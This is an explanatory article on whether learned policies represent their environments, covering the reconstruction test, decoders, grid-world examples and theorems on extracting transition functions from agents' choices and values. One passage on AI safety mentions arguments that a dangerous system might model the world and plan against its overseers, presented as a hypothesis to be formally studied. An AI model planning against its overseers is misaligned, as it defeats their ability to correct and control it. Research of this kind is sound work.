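# When does a learned policy represent its environment? The reconstruction test and the disputes about it

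## Policies, environments and what it might mean to represent one

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but for hard tasks they usually train one. A trained policy can steer a robot round a flat or give directions through a city even though nobody built a description of either place into it. Researchers disagree about whether such a policy represents its environment. Some of the disagreement concerns facts about particular neural networks, and some comes from the word "represent", which people use in several senses.

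The idea that an agent might represent its environment goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and try out alternatives on it before acting. Early AI researchers took up the idea and wrote such models by hand for toy worlds of blocks and pyramids. As Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts, the handmade models failed in realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks reopened the question, because a network might build up an internal approximation of its surroundings that no one designed, and researchers would then have to test whether it exists.

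### The parts of the problem

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with three rooms in a row: kitchen, hall and bedroom. The *environment* consists of the situations the robot can be in and the rules for how its movements lead from one to another. A *state* is one such situation, described fully enough that knowing more about the past wouldn't help predict what comes next. To keep the example simple, we treat the state as just the room the robot is in. An *action* is something the robot can do, which here means moving left, moving right or staying put.

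The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state s′ for every state s and action a, written P(s′ | s, a). Suppose a raised sill separates the hall from the bedroom, and the robot fails to climb it one time in ten. Then P(bedroom | hall, right) = 0.9 and P(hall | hall, right) = 0.1, while P(kitchen | hall, left) = 1. The probabilities for all nine pairs of room and action fully specify the dynamics of the flat.

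The robot does not see the state. Its camera points at the floor and gives it an *observation*, either carpet or tiles. If carpet covers the whole bedroom and half of the hall, a picture of carpet does not show which room the robot is in, so the robot will do better if it also keeps track of its moves. For this reason, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a *policy* as a mapping from the whole history of observations and actions, together with a task, to a distribution over actions, written π(a | h, g), where h is the history and g the task. "Clean the bedroom" and "return to the dock" require different moves from the same spot. A policy that takes such a goal as input is a *goal-conditioned policy*.

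The definition includes a task but doesn't mention reward. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal machinery, uses "policy" in an even more minimal sense, without taking a task as input or assuming a reward. It treats the policy and environment as two halves of one system, each with its own internal state and each taking the other's output as its input. In this sense, a thermostat has a policy, and so does a printed list of situations with an action next to each.

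### How training produces a policy

One way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the designer supplies a reward after each step. The reward is a number, perhaps one point for every newly clean patch of floor and a large penalty for a flat battery. The system tries actions without being told which ones are right, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over a run.

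Another way to learn a policy is by prediction. Engineers record a person steering the vacuum cleaner and train a network to give high probability to the action that the person took after each history. This is called behaviour cloning. Large language models are trained in the same way, but on a much broader task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) of almost any text. Zhu points out that the same recorded sequence can teach a network different things, depending on which item it has to predict. The network learns a policy by predicting the next action, and something about the transition function by predicting the picture that followed an action. Text contains both actions and their results, since people write down what they did and what happened. Andreas's *Language Models as World Models* begins with a story in which Penny warns Janet not to buy Jack a top, because he has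 one. A sensible continuation depends on who owns what, although the training procedure scores only the next word.

However the network is trained, the result is a set of *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They stay fixed once training ends. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs, and they change with every new picture from the camera. Weights and activations together are the system's *internals*.

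It matters whether one looks at the policy's weights or its activations. If the vacuum cleaner was trained in a single flat and always works there, training may have stored the flat's layout in the weights. If it was trained in a thousand flats and its owner puts it in a new one, the weights hold no information about that flat beyond what it shares with the others. Any information specific to the new flat has to reach the activations through the robot's pictures and moves since it was switched on.

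### State and dynamics

The phrase "world model" can refer to a representation of the environment's current state, such as where a robot is, or of its transition function (its dynamics), such as what happens if the robot turns left. This ambiguity causes much confusion. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only a representation of the state. In their robot-vacuum example, the network has a world model if a suitably simple function of its activations yields the robot's position on a floor plan. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases, such as when an equally simple function of the raw camera input yields the position, and they leave the effects of actions to future work.

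The survey *World Models* (2026) instead defines the term as a learned representation of environment dynamics. A network whose activations encoded the robot's position perfectly, but nothing about the consequences of moving, would meet the first definition but not this one. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates observation, state and dynamics, and treats dynamics as a learned function from the present state and action to the next state. Zhu prefers a definition wide enough to include structure, state or dynamics, and remarks that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Given these different definitions, two researchers could agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model, so the term is of little use unless they specify what the model represents.

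State and dynamics do depend on each other, as a standard engineering method shows. A filter estimates a hidden state from the history. Suppose the robot is known to be in the hall and tries to go right. The transition function gives a probability of 0.9 that it is now in the bedroom and 0.1 that it is still in the hall. The camera then shows carpet, which it does every time in the bedroom and half the time in the hall. The filter multiplies 0.9 by 1 and 0.1 by 0.5, which gives 0.90 against 0.05, or about 95 per cent for the bedroom. This calculation uses the transition function, but its output is only an estimate of the state. A trained network might reach the same estimate another way, for instance from a detail of the bedroom carpet that the engineer never noticed. Finding the estimate in its activations would therefore not show that the network also has the transition function in some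 form.

Andreas has proposed a finer scale, which Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* explains with models of the solar system. At the bottom is a lookup table, which stores answers to fixed questions. A map of the planets shows which one is nearest the Sun, but not where Mercury and Earth will be tomorrow. That requires an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets. An orrery cannot show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier, which requires a simulator that computes gravity. Mitchell adds a difficulty that the scale does not resolve. All these models are tools for a user who can read them, and what plays the user's part inside a brain or a network is poorly understood.

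### Model-based and model-free learning

Reinforcement learning methods fall into two families, which differ in whether the system has an explicit model of the transition function. In *model-based* learning, one component predicts what will follow from a given action. Designers either write this component or train it on recorded experience. The system can then compare courses of action by running them through the component before acting. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, searches through possible sequences of moves in a learned model.

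*Model-free* learning doesn't use the predictor. The training procedure either adjusts the policy directly or trains a value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and is used to choose the actions that score best. The textbook difference between the two kinds of learning is how they respond when the environment changes. If the door between the hall and the kitchen is shut, a model-based vacuum cleaner can correct its transition function for that door and plan again, while a model-free one keeps driving at the door until enough failures have changed its policy.

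In a model-based system, as Li and colleagues observe, the designers decide where the model is. (They also note that a network others call a world model, because it predicts the next observation, need not contain one in their own sense of a readable state.) It is harder to tell whether a model-free system contains a model. "Model-free" means that people built and trained the system without giving any component the job of prediction. The term doesn't cover what the weights encode after training. Reward depends on the consequences of actions, so information about consequences would be useful, and training may have produced some of it. Theorists have proved, under idealised assumptions, that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of the transition function.

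*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make the level unsolvable with one bad push. The agent's activations predicted which squares it would later step on and which way it would push the boxes, far better than the board alone did. Altering those activations could steer the agent into following a different plan. This is good evidence that a model-free policy can contain predictions about the effects of its own future moves. It is weaker evidence about the full transition function, since a plan covers the moves the agent is considering and may leave out many others.

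### Four claims under one name

The claim that a policy represents its environment may mean any of four things. One is that the policy's internals *carry information* about the environment, so that someone who had read them could guess its state or its rules better than someone who hadn't. Another is that the internals *resemble the environment in structure*, so that relations among internal states match relations among what they stand for. In the vacuum cleaner, the activation patterns for kitchen and bedroom might each lie close to the pattern for the hall and far from one another, as the rooms do. Hardly anyone expects a perfect match, and *World model*, a short wiki entry on the theory of agents, recommends a definition that explicitly allows for error.

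The system *uses* the information if its choice of action depends causally on the internal state in question, in the way that the state's supposed content predicts. For example, if the pattern for "hall" were replaced with the pattern for "bedroom", the robot would move as it does in the bedroom. The system can *simulate* the environment if it can work out the result of an action internally, without taking it, and then continue from that imagined result to the next step.

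When a trained policy acts well in an environment, the question is whether anything in its internals represents that environment, and in which of these senses. One proposed criterion, the reconstruction test, is that some process can recover a rough picture of the environment from the internals, and can do so for several environments.

People ask whether a policy represents its environment mainly because they want to predict what it will do in untested situations. Mitchell describes a network that played the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bats a ball at a wall of bricks, very well. Its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels, which suggests that it had learned patterns of pixels, whereas a human player would have learned about paddles and balls. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues studied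 navigation, among other tasks. Their language model gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but according to Quanta Magazine its performance fell sharply once they blocked one per cent of the streets at random. A consistent street map would have let it route around the closures. In both cases, good performance under familiar conditions was a poor guide to performance after a small change, and examining the internals might have given warning.

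The other reason is to find out what information a system holds. Behaviour reveals only the information that affects the tasks at hand, and a system may hold more than that, or less than its performance suggests. This matters in AI safety, where many arguments about dangerous systems assume something about their internals, for example that a system models the world and plans against its overseers. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* aims to replace such assumptions with theorems about which internal structures good performance implies. Its author would be equally excited by a disproof, in the form of a policy that performs robustly well without any such structure.

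## The reconstruction test, clause by clause

The reconstruction test is an informal proposal with no known author. Related ideas come up in forum discussions about whether different systems learn the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 LessWrong post, describes two hypothetical systems that explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. An experimenter then quizzes both about their models of the world, with tools for inspecting their internals if they are neural networks. The post is about which concepts the two would share, and neither it nor its comments offer a criterion for when a system represents its world at all.

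Some theorems come closer. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered an agent that performs nearly optimally across many altered versions of a world. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains that an outsider can reconstruct a model of the world by putting suitable queries to such an agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, similarly extract an approximate transition function from the choices of a goal-conditioned policy. Both results assume good performance and show that a model can then be recovered. The reconstruction test makes recovery the criterion and assumes nothing about performance, so a policy could pass despite acting badly or fail despite acting well.

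### The formal statement

The test needs a family of environments, such as all flats with three to six rooms. For each environment E in the family, researchers record the internals I(E) of a system that trained in E or is running in it. A decoder D takes these internals and returns a picture of the environment, D(I(E)). An error measure d gives the distance between the picture and the truth, with zero for a perfect picture. A threshold ε fixes how large the error can be before the picture no longer counts as a rough likeness. The researchers hold out some of the environments and build the decoder using only the others. The system passes if

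d(D(I(E)), E) ≤ ε

for every held-out environment E, or for some large share of them that the researchers named beforehand.

The decoder is the same for every environment, and only I(E) changes. So if the pictures of two flats differ in the right way, the difference must come from the internals.

A pass is stronger evidence than a failure. The criterion requires only that *some* process can recover the environment, so one working decoder is enough, while a decoder that fails may just be a poor one. A separate dispute concerns how much computation to allow the decoder, since a powerful one might perform computation that the system never did.

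### Decoders that need almost nothing from the system

Suppose researchers test a robot vacuum cleaner in a single flat, using a one-line decoder that prints that flat's floor plan whatever its input. The error is zero, so the robot passes, but any other system would pass with the same decoder. If people can choose the decoder after seeing the environment, a perfect decoder exists for every environment and every system. The test can distinguish between systems only if one decoder must work for several environments.

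A short list of known environments is hardly better. Suppose eight robots are each trained in a different flat, and whoever writes the decoder stores all eight floor plans in it. The decoder then needs only three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits, to select the right plan, because 2³ = 8. (In general, learning which of N equally likely cases is true gives log₂ N bits. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an informal explainer of a paper by Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, uses the same arithmetic.) A serial number from 0 to 7 in each robot's memory would supply the 3 bits. Nobody would call the serial number a representation of the flat, yet the decoder would print all eight plans perfectly, even if each took a million bits to write down, because it already contains them.

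Lengthening the list helps only slowly. With a thousand known flats, the robots need to supply 10 bits.

Testing on held-out environments blocks this trick. When a ninth robot arrives with serial number 8, the decoder has no stored plan for it. It can draw the new flat correctly only by using something in the robot's internals that varies with the layout in a regular way, so that what the decoder's builders learned from the first eight flats also applies to the ninth. The family of environments must also be large. If there are only eight possible flats and the builders know this, they can store all eight plans in the decoder, and holding out two of the flats achieves little.

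### A grid with nine cells

A small example shows what a decoder can and can't infer. A simulated rat lives in a 3-by-3 grid with food in cell 9. It can move up, down, left or right, and if it runs into a wall, it stays where it is. Each of the twelve boundaries between neighbouring cells can be open or have a wall, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 layouts. The family consists of the 431 layouts that leave every cell reachable, and it takes about 8.8 bits to pick out one of them.

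Suppose the rat's policy takes a shortest route to the food from every cell and goes right whenever right is among the best moves. The drawing shows the cell numbering and the policy's moves in three layouts, with F marking the food.

```
    Cells          Layout A         Layout B         Layout C
+---+---+---+    +---+---+---+    +---+---+---+    +---+---+---+
| 1   2   3 |    | →   →   ↓ |    | →   →   ↓ |    | →   →   ↓ |
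+   +   +   +    +   +   +   +    +   +   +   +    +---+   +   +
| 4   5   6 |    | →   ↓ | ↓ |    | →   →   ↓ |    | →   ↓ | ↓ |
+   +   +   +    +   +   +   +    +   +   +   +    +   +   +   +
| 7   8   9 |    | →   →   F |    | →   ↑ | F |    | →   →   F |
+---+---+---+    +---+---+---+    +---+---+---+    +---+---+---+
```

A decoder that sees the arrows but not the walls can infer that every arrow crosses an open passage, because a best move never runs into a wall. That settles eight of the twelve boundaries. In layout B, the rat in cell 8 is next to the food but goes up, so there must be a wall between 8 and 9.

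Layout A takes slightly more reasoning. From cell 5, the rat could reach the food in two moves by going right and then down, or down and then right. If both routes were open, it would go right. It goes down, so a wall must block the route through cell 6. The arrow in cell 6 shows that the passage from 6 to 9 is open, so the wall must be between 5 and 6.

Layout C has the same wall as A and another between cells 1 and 4, but the arrows are identical. The extra wall doesn't change the moves because the rat never wants to cross that boundary. The same is true of the boundaries between 2 and 5 and between 4 and 7. The arrows in layout A therefore show whether there is a wall at nine of the boundaries but not at these three, so eight different layouts fit the arrows equally well. No decoder that works from the moves alone can tell these eight apart.

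A decoder with access to the internals might do better. If the policy is a stored list of arrows, the internals contain no more information than the moves. But a neural network that trained in layout C will have run into the extra wall many times, and some trace of this may remain in its weights even though it makes no difference to the final policy.

### How rough is rough?

The simplest error measure for the grid counts the boundaries that the decoder gets wrong. A decoder that works from the arrows in layout A and assumes that the three unsettled boundaries are open makes at most three mistakes. If the threshold allows three, the policy passes, but so would many things that hold no information about the grid. A grid of nine cells can have at most four inner walls if every cell is to stay reachable, so a drawing with no inner walls gets at most four boundaries wrong. A decoder that ignores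 the rat and always returns this empty drawing would pass in 239 of the 431 layouts if the threshold allows three mistakes, and in only 13 if it allows one. The threshold is therefore meaningless unless researchers also report how well the best fixed drawing does, and they should credit the system only with its improvement over that drawing.

The choice of error measure can also reverse the result of the test. Suppose the true layout is C and the decoder draws A. The decoder has then assigned probability 1 to reaching cell 4 by going down from cell 1, when the true probability is 0. A measure that takes the worst error over all pairs of cell and action gives this drawing the worst possible score. Averaging over all 36 pairs gives it a very good score, because only two pairs are wrong (down from cell 1 and up from cell 4). The missing wall matters to someone who wants to know what the rat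 would do if the food moved to cell 4, but not to someone who only wants to predict how the rat gets to the food where it is now.

Researchers also have to decide which features of the environment to reconstruct. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a board of 36 black and white pixels, which a player can flip one at a time. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels round the rim and black ones in the inner square. The post suggests that, if both systems had to use short programs, the first might divide the board into halves and the second into rim and centre. If so, a decoder that looks for halves could succeed on one system and fail on the other, although both play the game well. The failure would show only that the researchers had looked for a feature the system did not need.

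### Weights or activations

The formal statement doesn't specify whether I(E) means weights or activations. The two readings require different experiments, and the same policy can pass the test under one and fail it under the other.

On the *weights reading*, researchers train a separate policy in each of many layouts and use the decoder to try to recover each layout from the weights of the policy trained there. On the *activations reading*, they train a single policy, perhaps on thousands of layouts, and then fix its weights. They let it explore a new layout and try to recover that layout from its activations.

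The policy for layout A passes the weights reading, or at least contributes to a pass, if a decoder can recover the arrows from its weights and most of the walls from the arrows. But in layout B, the policy still follows the arrows for A, and in cell 8 it pushes against the wall forever. Its activations may encode which cell it is in, but they encode nothing about where B's walls are, so it fails the activations reading.

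Another rat has trained on thousands of layouts and learned to explore. It feels the walls around it, remembers them, and plans a route. After thirty moves in a new grid, its activations may contain a good map, including the wall between 1 and 4 that can't be inferred from the arrows. But this rat can't pass the weights reading, because its weights are fixed and give the decoder the same input in every layout.

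Each reading has its own practical difficulties. Two networks trained in the same layout from different random starting points can end up with the same arrows but very different weights. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the output. A decoder that relies on a wall being encoded at a fixed place in the weights will therefore fail. It can avoid the problem by running each network on all the cells and collecting the arrows, but then it is decoding the network's behaviour, and it loses any trace of walls that don't affect the moves. The weights reading also requires training hundreds of networks, which is impractical for large ones.

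The weights reading is strictly a test of a training procedure, because each policy holds at most one map and the test is whether the procedure reliably puts the right map into each. *Convergence Towards World-Models*, a forum essay, gives a reason to expect some success. For feedback to improve a policy, something has to identify which actions led to a reward. That requires a connection between observations, actions and rewards, which carries information about how the environment works. The essay concludes that even a system that tries out simple rules at random is learning about its world, "if only implicitly". This argument makes it plausible that some information about the layout gets into the weights, but it doesn't show that there is enough for a recognisable map.

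For the activations reading, researchers have to say when they record the activations, since the rat needs time to explore the new grid. They also have to consider what the rat can sense. If it sees the whole grid from above, its activations will contain the layout from the first moment because its input does. Li and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of a world model, and the reconstruction test needs a similar restriction, for instance that the decoder must do better from the activations than from the current observation.

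Under either reading, the test can't show that a system represents something that all the environments share. The 431 grids differ only in their walls, so they can only test whether the rat represents the walls. The food, for example, is always in cell 9. The decoder's builders can include this fact in the decoder, so a correct drawing of the food is no evidence that the rat represents where the food is. Testing that would require varying the food's position, and allowing all nine positions would expand the family to 3,879 environments. The same problem applies to the rule that running into a wall leaves the rat where it was.

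### A policy that succeeds everywhere and has no map

A policy can cope with hundreds of different mazes without forming a picture of any of them. Suppose the rat follows a simple rule and keeps its right side to the wall. If the way to its right is open, it turns right and takes a step. Otherwise it goes straight on if it can, left if it can't, and back the way it came if both are blocked. It has no memory, and each move depends only on the walls it can feel at that moment.

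Suppose the rat starts in cell 1 facing down, with the outer wall on its right. The rule takes it along the outer wall and round any inner walls attached to it. Cell 9 is in a corner of the grid, so the rat eventually reaches it in all 431 layouts. But if there are no inner walls and the food is in the centre, the rat will go round the edge for ever.

The wall follower nevertheless fails both readings of the test. Its rule is the same in every layout, so a decoder can learn nothing about a particular layout from the weights. Its activations register only the walls around the rat's current cell, not which cell that is or which way the rat is facing, and this information is lost once the rat moves on. Success in many environments is therefore not enough to pass, although the theorems above show that sufficiently good performance can be enough. The wall follower doesn't perform that well, since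 in layout B it takes six moves to reach the food when four would do.

This case also shows that the recording has to be a snapshot. If researchers logged the wall follower's activations and moves over its whole journey, and knew its rule and starting position, they could trace its path and map every cell it visited. But they would be relying on their own record of the journey, because the rat never stored a map. If the test allowed complete logs, nearly anything that moved through a maze and touched its walls would pass.

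### What the decoder may take for granted

The decoder inferred walls from the arrows by assuming that the food was in cell 9, that the policy took shortest routes, and that it went right when there was a choice. Some of these assumptions contribute more to the inference than others.

The decoder doesn't need to be told where the food is, because every path of arrows ends in cell 9. The rule for ties matters more. Without it, the downward arrow in cell 5 of layout A might be one of two equally good moves, so the decoder could no longer infer the wall between 5 and 6 with certainty. It could still infer the wall between 8 and 9 in layout B, because going up from cell 8 is worse than going right unless a wall is in the way. If we also drop the assumption of shortest routes, the decoder can't infer anything with certainty, since the rat in cell 8 may have made a mistake or may prefer going up.

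*How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* illustrates the same dependence with a mouse that chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. An observer who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese can conclude that the cheese is in the yellow boxes, while one who doesn't know this learns only that the mouse prefers yellow. How much the observer can learn also depends on the goal. If the goal is trivial, such as reaching any state at all, every policy is optimal, so learning that a particular one is optimal reveals nothing about the environment. The explainer concedes that such information falls far short of showing that an agent contains anything that deserves the name "world model".

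A reasonable rule is that the builders of a decoder may include anything that holds across the whole family of environments, such as the meaning of each action, the way the network encodes its inputs, and the position of the food if it never changes. They may not include anything specific to one held-out environment, such as a hint that its grid has a wall near the top.

By this rule, the builders may assume that the policy is optimal, since they make the same assumption about every environment. But the assumption may be false. Suppose that a network trains in layout A and always starts in cell 1. It learns to go right twice and then down twice, and after that it hardly ever enters cell 8. Its move there is an accident of training, and might well be up. If it is, a decoder that assumes optimality will draw a wall between 8 and 9 that doesn't exist. The test provides some protection, because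 researchers compare each drawing with the true layout, so false assumptions will show up as errors in the held-out environments. A decoder could avoid this particular error by trusting only the arrows along the routes that the rat takes, but it would then have no evidence about most of the grid.

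## How much of an environment can be recovered from a policy

The rat's arrows don't show whether three boundaries in its grid have walls, because a wall there would not change its way to the food. If an experimenter could also send the rat to cell 4, its first move from cell 1 would show whether a wall separates the two cells. Different goals depend on different parts of the environment, so a system that can pursue many goals should reveal more about its environment than one with a single goal. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned policy determine the whole transition function, up to an error that shrinks as the policy improves or handles longer tasks.

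### Goals, depth and regret

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities must stay constant over time. The agent also has to see the state directly, which rules out a vacuum cleaner whose camera shows only carpet or tiles. An experimenter gives the agent a goal instead of a reward.

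The simplest goals require a situation to hold now, at the next step or eventually, as in "be in the kitchen eventually". Experimenters can chain such goals into a sequence that the agent must complete in order. The *depth* of a sequence is the number of sub-goals, so "clean the kitchen, then clean the bedroom, then return to the dock" has depth 3. Experimenters can also join several sequences with "or". The agent then succeeds by completing any one of them, and the depth is that of the longest sequence.

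To measure competence, Richens and colleagues compare the agent with the best possible policy for each goal. An agent satisfies a *regret bound* with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × probability that the best policy succeeds.

If the best policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The agent must be optimal if δ is 0, and any agent qualifies if δ is 1. The theorem assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic, but nothing about its architecture or training.

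### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the sill between the hall and the bedroom is now so high that the robot gets over it only three times in ten. An experimenter who doesn't know this wants to estimate P(bedroom | hall, right) from the robot's choices.

The experimenter gives the robot a goal made up of two tasks joined by "or". In both, the robot drives right from the hall 100 times, returning to the hall after each attempt. It completes the first task if it ends up in the bedroom at most k times, and the second if it ends up there more than k times. The goal also specifies a different first action for each task, such as going right for the first and staying put for the second. The robot's first action shows which task it has chosen, so the experimenter needn't watch the 100 attempts.

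The number of successful crossings follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances of success:

| k | At most k crossings | More than k crossings | Better task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.98 | more than k |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.54 | more than k |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | at most k |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.01 | at most k |

As the experimenter raises k, an optimal robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 30, the median number of crossings. The procedure subtracts a half and divides by the 100 tries to get an estimate of 0.295. She repeats this for each of the flat's 27 combinations of room, action and next room. Testing 100 values of k for each combination would take 2,700 questions, but a search that halves the range each time needs only about seven per combination.

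An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but the regret bound limits the error. Suppose δ is 0.5, so the robot may choose the worse task only if that task is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. If the true probability is 0.3, it may choose either task when k is from 28 to 31, but must choose "more than k" below that range and "at most k" above it. The switch therefore comes somewhere from 28 to 32, so the estimate is off by at most 0.025 even with this loose bound.

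The procedure is a decoder in the sense of the reconstruction test, since the same steps work for every environment that meets the assumptions. It starts from a given list of states and actions, because the goals refer to them by name, and recovers how the actions lead from one state to another.

### The error bound and its limits

For goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues give the bound

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

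where P is the true transition probability and P̂ the estimate. Here n is the depth of the goal, not the number of tries. Each try adds two sub-goals, one for driving right from the hall and one for where the robot ends up, and the opening move adds one more. A task with 100 tries therefore has depth 201. For P = 0.3, the bound is 0.046 if the robot is optimal and 0.065 if δ is 0.5, which is looser than the direct calculation above. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly like δ/√n + 1/n.

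As long as δ is below 1, the bound goes to zero as n grows. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate transition function implicit in its choices if it meets the regret bound on very long tasks.

The bound is weaker for rare events because it limits the absolute error, which can be small even when the estimate is wrong by a large factor. Suppose a fault strands the robot once in every 200 attempts. Over 100 attempts, the most likely number of faults is zero, so an optimal robot would bet on "at most 0", just as it would if the fault were impossible. With 100 attempts, this procedure can't distinguish any probability below about 0.7 per cent from zero.

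The theorem also gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues proved separately that no decoder could give one. They consider a *myopic* agent, which is optimal for every goal about the next state but may fail at longer goals. Suppose such a robot goes right when its goal is to be in the bedroom at the next step. This choice would be optimal if going right always worked, but also if all three actions had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the bedroom. The choice is therefore compatible with any value of P(bedroom | hall, right), and no decoder can use it to bound that probability. It shows only that going right is at least as likely to work as the alternatives, which is much less information than a transition function contains.

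### Extraction from agents with a known model

To see how the method copes when its assumptions fail, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five different states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then applied a simplified version of the procedure and averaged the error over the transition probabilities:

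| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goal depth reduced the error up to a depth of about 50, but made little difference beyond that. More training helped much more, which makes sense because deeper goals can't extract information that the agent never acquired. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

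The results are hard to judge because the paper doesn't compare them with a fixed guess. In an environment where most transitions are impossible, a guess of zero is often right. A more serious limitation is that all the agents were model-based, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that researchers already know is there, but provides no evidence that model-free agents have one.

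### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the policy is deterministic and the environment is fully observed. These two assumptions exclude many real systems, since policies often choose actions at random and robots rarely see the full state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

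If a policy is random, the experimenter looks for the k at which "at most k" becomes the robot's more probable choice. This works only if δ is below one half. A robot that tossed a coin between the two tasks would succeed half the time at every k, because the two tasks' chances of success add up to 1. No policy can have a success rate above 1, so the coin-tossing robot would always do at least half as well as the best policy. It would therefore satisfy the regret bound with δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the sill.

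When δ is below one half, an estimate is still possible if the agent acts randomly, but it is less precise. With 100 tries, P = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for deterministic agents.

Cifuentes showed that the result also holds with hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. This is because the tasks have no time limit. A robot that moves at random will eventually drive right from the hall 100 times, and its chance of having crossed the sill at most k times in those attempts is the same as for a robot that can see. It may complete the task without being able to tell that it has. Only the opening move requires knowledge, because it is a bet on how often the crossing succeeds.

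This version depends on describing the goals in terms of the true states. If the experimenter could describe them only in terms of what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, all policies would do equally well and nothing about the environment could be inferred from their choices. Cifuentes also suggests that penalising slow completion might make the theorem false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

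The same paper simplifies the goals by asking the robot to choose between succeeding on its next r tries and failing on its next s tries, instead of counting crossings out of 100. A robot with a 0.3 chance of crossing should prefer three failures in a row (0.7³ = 0.34) to one success (0.30), but it should prefer one success to four failures in a row (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Those two choices imply that the probability is between 0.276 and 0.318. Richens and colleagues used goals of this type in their experiments, and Cifuentes proved that the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the general bound above.

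Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find these goals unnatural and point out that succeeding at them amounts to modelling individual transition probabilities. The result for hidden states supports this, because it reduces the task to a bet on one probability. An agent that always bets well on how often a crossing succeeds must have some information about that frequency. The theorem's interest therefore depends on whether generally capable agents would do well on such bets. A robot might be excellent at cleaning every room in any order and still bet badly on whether it will cross a sill more than 30 times in 100. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also suffice, but they haven't proved it.

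### Working back from values

Many model-free agents also estimate how good each action is, and Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover the transition function from these estimates. A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a, g), is the total reward that will follow, for goal g, if the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step. Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

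Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, r is the reward for arriving there, and V is the value of continuing from there. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent adjusts Q until it fits its experience of the environment. Letcher and colleagues keep Q fixed and adjust a candidate P until the two sides agree. They call this *P-learning*.

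With one goal, more than one reconstruction may fit the Q-values. In a 3-by-3 grid with no inner walls, cells 6 and 8 are both one step from the food in cell 9. If the only reward is for reaching the food, both cells have the same value, so we can't tell from the Q-value of a move from cell 5 which of the two it leads to. A second goal in cell 3 would distinguish them, because cell 6 is one step from cell 3 and cell 8 is three steps away.

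The number of goals needed depends on how predictable the environment is:

- If every action has a single certain outcome, one goal is enough for almost any reward function. The exceptions are those that leave two states with exactly the same value, as the food does.
- If actions can lead to any state with any probability, the number of goals must generally be at least the number of states. Each goal contributes one linear equation, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the next states.
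- If each action has at most N possible outcomes, N − 1 suitable goals suffice when the experimenter knows which outcomes are possible, and 2N − 1 when she doesn't.

Letcher and colleagues describe environments where, with only one goal, even the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor do not determine the transition function.

When there are too few goals, many transition functions fit the Q-values equally well. The simplest form of P-learning, which stores each transition probability as a separate entry, returns the one closest to its starting guess, so part of the recovered function comes from the method rather than from the Q-values.

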